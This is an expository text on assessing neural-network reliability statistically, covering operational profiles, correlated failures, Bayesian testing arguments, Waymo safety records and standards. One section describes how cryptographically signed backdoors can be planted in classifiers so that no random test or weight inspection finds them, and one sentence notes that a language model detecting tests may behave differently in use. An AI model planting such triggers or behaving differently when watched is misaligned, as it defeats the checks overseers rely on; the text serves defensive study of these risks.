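An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. It is the data distribution $D$ of the deployed system, which may differ from that of the test set. If kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the inputs and the network fails on a share $p_i$ of them, the failure probability per input is

$$a=\sum_i w_i\,p_i.$$

A failure here means a wrong answer, not just a changed prediction. The same network can have very different failure probabilities in different places. Suppose its failure rates depend on the weather and the light:

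| Condition | Failure rate | Share of inputs in a dry city | Share in a wet city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 in a million | 70% | 50% |
| Clear night | 10 in a million | 29% | 30% |
| Heavy rain | 100 in a million | 1% | 20% |
| All inputs | | 4.6 in a million | 23.5 in a million |

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, turned this sum into a procedure:

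1. Divide the input space into cells smaller than the shortest distance between data points with different labels, so that each cell should have a single true class.
2. Estimate each cell's share of the operational profile by replacing every data point with a small bell curve and adding the curves up.
3. Take a cell's true class from the data points in it. If it has none, use the network's most common answer there.
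4. Draw random inputs from the cell and count the errors.
5. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of the profile, and add up the results.

One test of the method used artificial data in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The network's error rate was 0.30% when all cells counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by how often inputs fell in them, because inputs were most common near the decision boundary. The method gave an upper limit of just under 0.49% with 97.5% confidence.

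The limit of 0.49% seems too low. The network misclassified 1.8% of the test points, and if those points came from the operational profile, as the method assumes of the data, the test error estimates the same probability. On a second artificial dataset, the method gave 0.83%, while the test error was 8%. The third step is a likely cause. Where a cell contains no data, the procedure treats the network's majority answer as correct, so a region in which the network is consistently wrong counts as error-free.

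Later work by Dong and colleagues has a similar problem with images. They estimated a failure probability of 0.047% for an ordinary MNIST network that misclassified 2.35% of unaltered test images. They pick images at random from the data and weight each one by its estimated density. If the data already represent the operational profile, this counts common kinds of images twice, because they are picked more often and also have larger weights.

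The weighting is still useful when the test data do not match the expected use, since a tester can keep the error rates and change only the shares. It can also guide repairs. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching for the adversarial examples that a system is relatively likely to encounter, because fixing very unlikely ones barely improves its reliability.

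### From a wrong answer to an accident

Not every wrong prediction causes harm, and a second device may catch those that could. Dong and colleagues examine both points for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. Experts first consider what would happen if data passed between the vehicle's parts were wrong, late or missing. In one chain of events they identify, a misclassified object leads to erratic navigation, and the vehicle then fails to keep a safe distance.

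A fault tree combines these chains. Where either of two rare events is enough to cause the next one, their probabilities roughly add. Where both must happen, the probabilities multiply, if the events are independent. Dong and colleagues assigned no numerical target to the vehicle, because they lacked records of how often human divers and remote operators have accidents. The calculation would look like this with invented numbers:

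- The network misreads an object on 1 approach in 10,000.
- A separate sonar fails to give a warning on 1 approach in 1,000.
- If both fail, the vehicle hits the object one time in ten.
- A mission includes 50 approaches.

The collision probability per mission is then $10^{-4}\times10^{-3}\times0.1\times50=5\times10^{-7}$, which meets a target of one in a million. But suppose each device fails only in clouds of silt, which occur on 1% of approaches. The average failure rates stay the same if the network fails on 1% of those approaches and the sonar on 10%. Both now fail on $0.01\times0.01\times0.1=10^{-5}$ of all approaches, a hundred times as often as before, and the collision probability rises to $5\times10^{-5}$.

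With $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ for the two devices' failure probabilities in condition $x$, and separate chance errors within each condition, the general formula is

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}]=\mathbb{E}[p_1(x)\,p_2(x)]=\mathbb{E}[p_1(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[p_2(x)]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_1(x),p_2(x)\big).$$

The covariance is positive if both devices are more likely to fail under the same conditions. If the backup is a second copy of the same network, the covariance is the variance of $p(x)$, so the average violation probability alone does not determine how much the backup helps.

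### Many demands and many copies

A failure probability of one in a million sounds small, but a system in wide use faces many demands. If $n$ demands are independent and each fails with probability $a$, the chance of at least one failure is $1-(1-a)^n$:

| Number of demands | $a=10^{-6}$ | $a=10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |

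To keep the chance of any failure in a million demands below 1%, the failure probability per demand has to be about $10^{-8}$.

Copies of one network break the independence assumption. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each face one demand, with a failure probability of one in a million. If their inputs are unrelated, the chance that at least one vehicle fails is 0.1%, and the chance that two or more fail is about one in 2 million. If they all receive the same input, the chance of any failure is only one in a million, but then all 1,000 vehicles fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, so a city cannot use the average to decide whether to prepare for one stalled vehicle at a time or a thousand. In December 2025, a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco, and many driverless taxis stopped in the road at around the same time.

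Dependence also weakens test results. Suppose a tester records a million camera frames on 300 drives and finds no failure. If the frames were independent, this would support a failure rate below 3 in a million. But if light and weather stay the same for a whole drive, and some conditions cause failures throughout, the result supports only the claim that fewer than 1% of drives have such conditions.

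*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives a way to include doubts about independence in a reliability claim. In an example from *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), confidence that the failure probability is below 1% at first rises with every success. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence later falls, eventually to zero. This is because a very long run without failures becomes better evidence that successes come in long runs than that failures are rare.

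### The limit of testing alone

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the low failure rates required of life-critical software. By the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence in a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand identical test rigs would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the modest failure rates of several redundant programs to get a lower one, because showing that the programs fail independently would take just as much testing.

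Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by a Bayesian argument. If one starts with no useful knowledge of a system's failure rate and sees it run for $t$ hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another $t$ hours without one is only about one half. Confidence that a system will run for a long time without failing therefore requires a failure-free record at least as long, or other evidence.

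Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

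Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replied that assessors seldom start without evidence. For example, a car may have a simple emergency-braking system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and similar systems may have a good record. The usual Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, which states how likely every possible failure rate is, and nobody can justify one in such detail. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states a confidence $\theta$ that the car meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, and the method finds the least favourable prior distribution consistent with that statement.

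If the cars drive $n$ miles without a death, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, and the rest on a rate just above the limit $b$ that the assessor wants to establish. The confidence that the rate is below $b$ is then

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Zhao and colleagues chose a goal a hundred times better than human drivers. To show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the formula requires:

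| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

A prior confidence of 90% thus cuts the driving that Kalra and Paddock call for by three quarters, while one of 10% makes the requirement stricter than theirs. The saving depends on justifying 90% confidence in a failure rate of about one in 10 billion miles, which no test could confirm directly. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on the fraction of earlier, similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of safety faults. Such records exist for some conventional software but barely for neural networks, so Zhao and colleagues rely on simpler backup systems in their argument.

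By the same theorem, a single death raises the requirement for 90% prior confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The method has to allow for the possibility that a car meeting the goal has the lowest possible death rate, which Zhao and colleagues put at one in $10^{15}$ miles. A death would be almost impossible for such a car, so when one happens it counts heavily against the prior belief that the car meets the goal. The assumed lowest rate has almost no effect on the requirement if there are no deaths, but after one death, raising it to one in $10^{11}$ miles would reduce the requirement to about 710 million miles.

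Incomplete records can also make a cautious calculation too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a danger. If the log contains only the total number of failures, an assessor might treat them as a single kind. Even with the least favourable prior, this can give more confidence than the full log would justify. They correct for this by calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two kinds and reporting the lowest. The result can be very conservative. In one example with two failures of unknown kind, the lowest confidence stayed at zero however many successes the monitor had.

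### The record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis now provide evidence on the scale that Kalra and Paddock considered. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By June 2026, Waymo had passed 270 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation.

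That calculation assumes no deaths, but the record contains at least one. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo taxi, and one person died. The taxi did not cause the crash, but the comparison with human drivers counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the exact statistical limit requires about 435 million miles. Also, the 2013 death rate covers all American roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets.

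The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Over the 270 million miles, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,026, a difference far too large to be due to chance. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, Waymo reported 47 fewer up to March 2026, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 50. Allowing for chance in the 3, and taking the 50 as correct, the true reduction is at least 84% with 95% confidence.

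Most of these figures come from the company, although Quartz (2026) reported that the research had passed peer review. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

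The record is also an average over changing software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version that was tested. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry some evidence over to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the 95% claim given a prior confidence of 90%. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

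All this evidence comes from after release. Waymo describes the record as a retrospective validation and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready. The record supports a claim about injuries on the kinds of roads where the taxis already drive, but it doesn't yet settle how death rates compare. According to Quartz, those roads are pre-mapped urban roads.

### Inputs that change after release

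An averaged guarantee applies only to the distribution of inputs used to calculate it. If the network is later used under different conditions, such as in a city with more rain, it may receive its hardest inputs more often. The guarantee may also not hold even if conditions stay the same, because a language model that can detect tests may behave differently in use from the start.

One repair is to compute the highest failure rate over all distributions close to the tested one, much as Wang and colleagues do for perturbations. The result depends on what "close" means. For a tested failure rate of one in a million, three common definitions give very different limits:

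| Assumption about the new distribution | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|
| No input is more than 10 times as likely as before | 0.001% |
| Every event's probability changes by at most 0.1 percentage points | 0.1% |
| The Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most 0.01 | 0.16% |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A value of 0.01 is small, about what results from moving a bell curve by a seventh of its standard deviation. To raise the failure rate from $a$ to $q$, a new distribution needs a divergence of at least

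$$q\ln\frac qa+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-a}.$$

For $a=10^{-6}$, this stays below 0.01 until $q$ reaches 0.16%. A slight change in the distribution can therefore multiply the rate of rare failures by 1,600 if the whole change falls on the failing inputs. Limits of this kind are sound but usually too loose for a strict safety target. The limit on how much more likely any input becomes is far more useful, but somebody has to justify the factor of 10.

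As another repair, Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile during use and running a program that detects sudden changes in it. This can reveal a change much sooner than waiting for failures. If heavy rain rises from 1% to 20% of inputs, a hundred independent inputs will contain about 20 rainy ones instead of 1. By contrast, if the failure rate rises from one in a million to ten in a million, it takes about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Monitoring the profile also needs no labels. However, it can detect only changes in the features it tracks, and the system still needs a safe way to respond.

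A company can also limit the harm from an unnoticed change by releasing a system in stages. Salako and Muhammad recommend updating the safety claim as a fleet grows in controlled steps. A staged release exposes fewer people while there is still little evidence, but it takes longer.

### Groups that an average hides

Even if the distribution stays the same, a network with a low average failure rate can still fail often on some group of inputs. If a group makes up a share $g$ of all inputs, an average failure rate of $a$ guarantees only that the group's rate is at most $a/g$. With an average of 0.1%, the failure rate could be 10% for a group that makes up 1% of inputs, and 100% for a group that makes up 0.1%.

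Dong and colleagues' experiment with a small wheeled robot includes a real example. The robot's network detects five kinds of traffic signs, and its score for each is the average precision, a measure of detection quality with a maximum of 1:

| Sign | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.995 | 0.791 |
| Park | 0.982 | 0.821 |
| Cycle | 0.986 | 0.887 |
| Cross | 0.989 | 0.985 |
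| One-way | 0.990 | 0.520 |
| Average | 0.988 | 0.801 |

Adversarial training barely lowered the network's score on one sign but cut it by nearly half on another, even though the average of 0.801 suggests a moderate loss.

An average over the driving records could hide a difference between cities in the same way. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception to the Insurance Institute's average. Austin accounted for 7% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026 (15.8 million of 220 million). If the taxis had crashed as often as human drivers in Austin and 82% less often everywhere else, the overall reduction would still have been about 76%, assuming human drivers crash equally often in all the cities.

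A separate guarantee for each group could address this, but small groups provide little evidence. For example, at the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta. Taxis no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a 30% chance of having no such crashes there.

The number of groups also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as rain, darkness and road works, define 1,024 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in all of them, a tester must test 988 inputs from each without a failure, or about a million in total. The same claim about the overall average requires 299 inputs without a failure. If one combination occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the tester would have to collect about 10 million random inputs to find 988 examples of it.

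Conditional value at risk gives a limit for groups without requiring the tester to name them. The average violation probability over the worst 1% of inputs is an upper limit on the average for every group that makes up at least 1% of the data. Of the two imaginary networks with an average violation probability of 0.1%, the one whose failures are spread evenly has a limit of 0.1%, and the one that always fails on one input in a thousand has a limit of 10%. The tester needs $p(x)$ for many separate inputs to compute the limit, and it may be too pessimistic because the worst 1% of inputs may have nothing in common. It also does not apply to groups that make up less than 1% of the data.

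### Faults that random tests cannot find

The failures discussed so far arise by accident during training. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that whoever trains a classifier can also plant failures deliberately, and that no practical test will find them. Their method uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

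The planted part of the classifier reads certain details of the input, such as the last digits of its pixel values, as a message with a signature. The classifier changes its answer if the signature is valid and otherwise answers normally. The holder of the key can give almost any input a valid signature by altering it very slightly, while anyone else would have to forge one. If a random input has a valid signature with probability $2^{-128}$, the chance that a billion random tests will find one is about $3\times10^{-30}$.

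Such a classifier has practically the same average violation probability as an honestly trained one, and a statistical guarantee about it is true. But the guarantee offers no protection against someone who holds the key. This is an extreme case of the opponent who chooses the perturbation, because even a skilled attacker cannot find these failures without the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some training methods even inspecting the weights does not distinguish the planted classifier from an honest one. A sound verifier can never certify the planted classifier as locally robust, because it isn't. A fast, sound verifier therefore cannot regularly certify honest classifiers of the same kind, because that would tell the two apart.

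Randomised smoothing partly protects against planted faults. The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues holds for any classifier $F$, so no alteration within the certified radius can change the majority vote, even one with a valid signature. However, every answer takes many runs of the network, and a fault whose trigger exceeds the radius could still work. A buyer can also train the network or control who does, but this gives up much of the convenience of buying one.

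### How standards treat the evidence

Current standards accept both statistical and formal evidence without ranking one above the other. The first part of ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, appeared in 2021 and classifies assessment methods as statistical, formal or empirical. The second part, from 2023, covers using formal methods to prove properties over a stated range of inputs. ISO later began work on a third part about statistical methods. Neither published part sets an acceptable violation probability.

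The standards for road vehicles mostly regulate the development process and the safety argument. Salako and Muhammad describe how ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development and checks must be. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any faulty part, for example when a perception system misjudges a scene, and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, gives a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim. A bound on the violation probability can support one step of a safety argument.

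The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to requiring a probabilistic claim. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand to suit each system's purpose. They must also achieve an appropriate level of robustness, take measures against adversarial examples and manipulated training data, and monitor the systems after release. The Act gives no numbers, so providers have to choose and defend the tolerance, the distribution and the statistical confidence.
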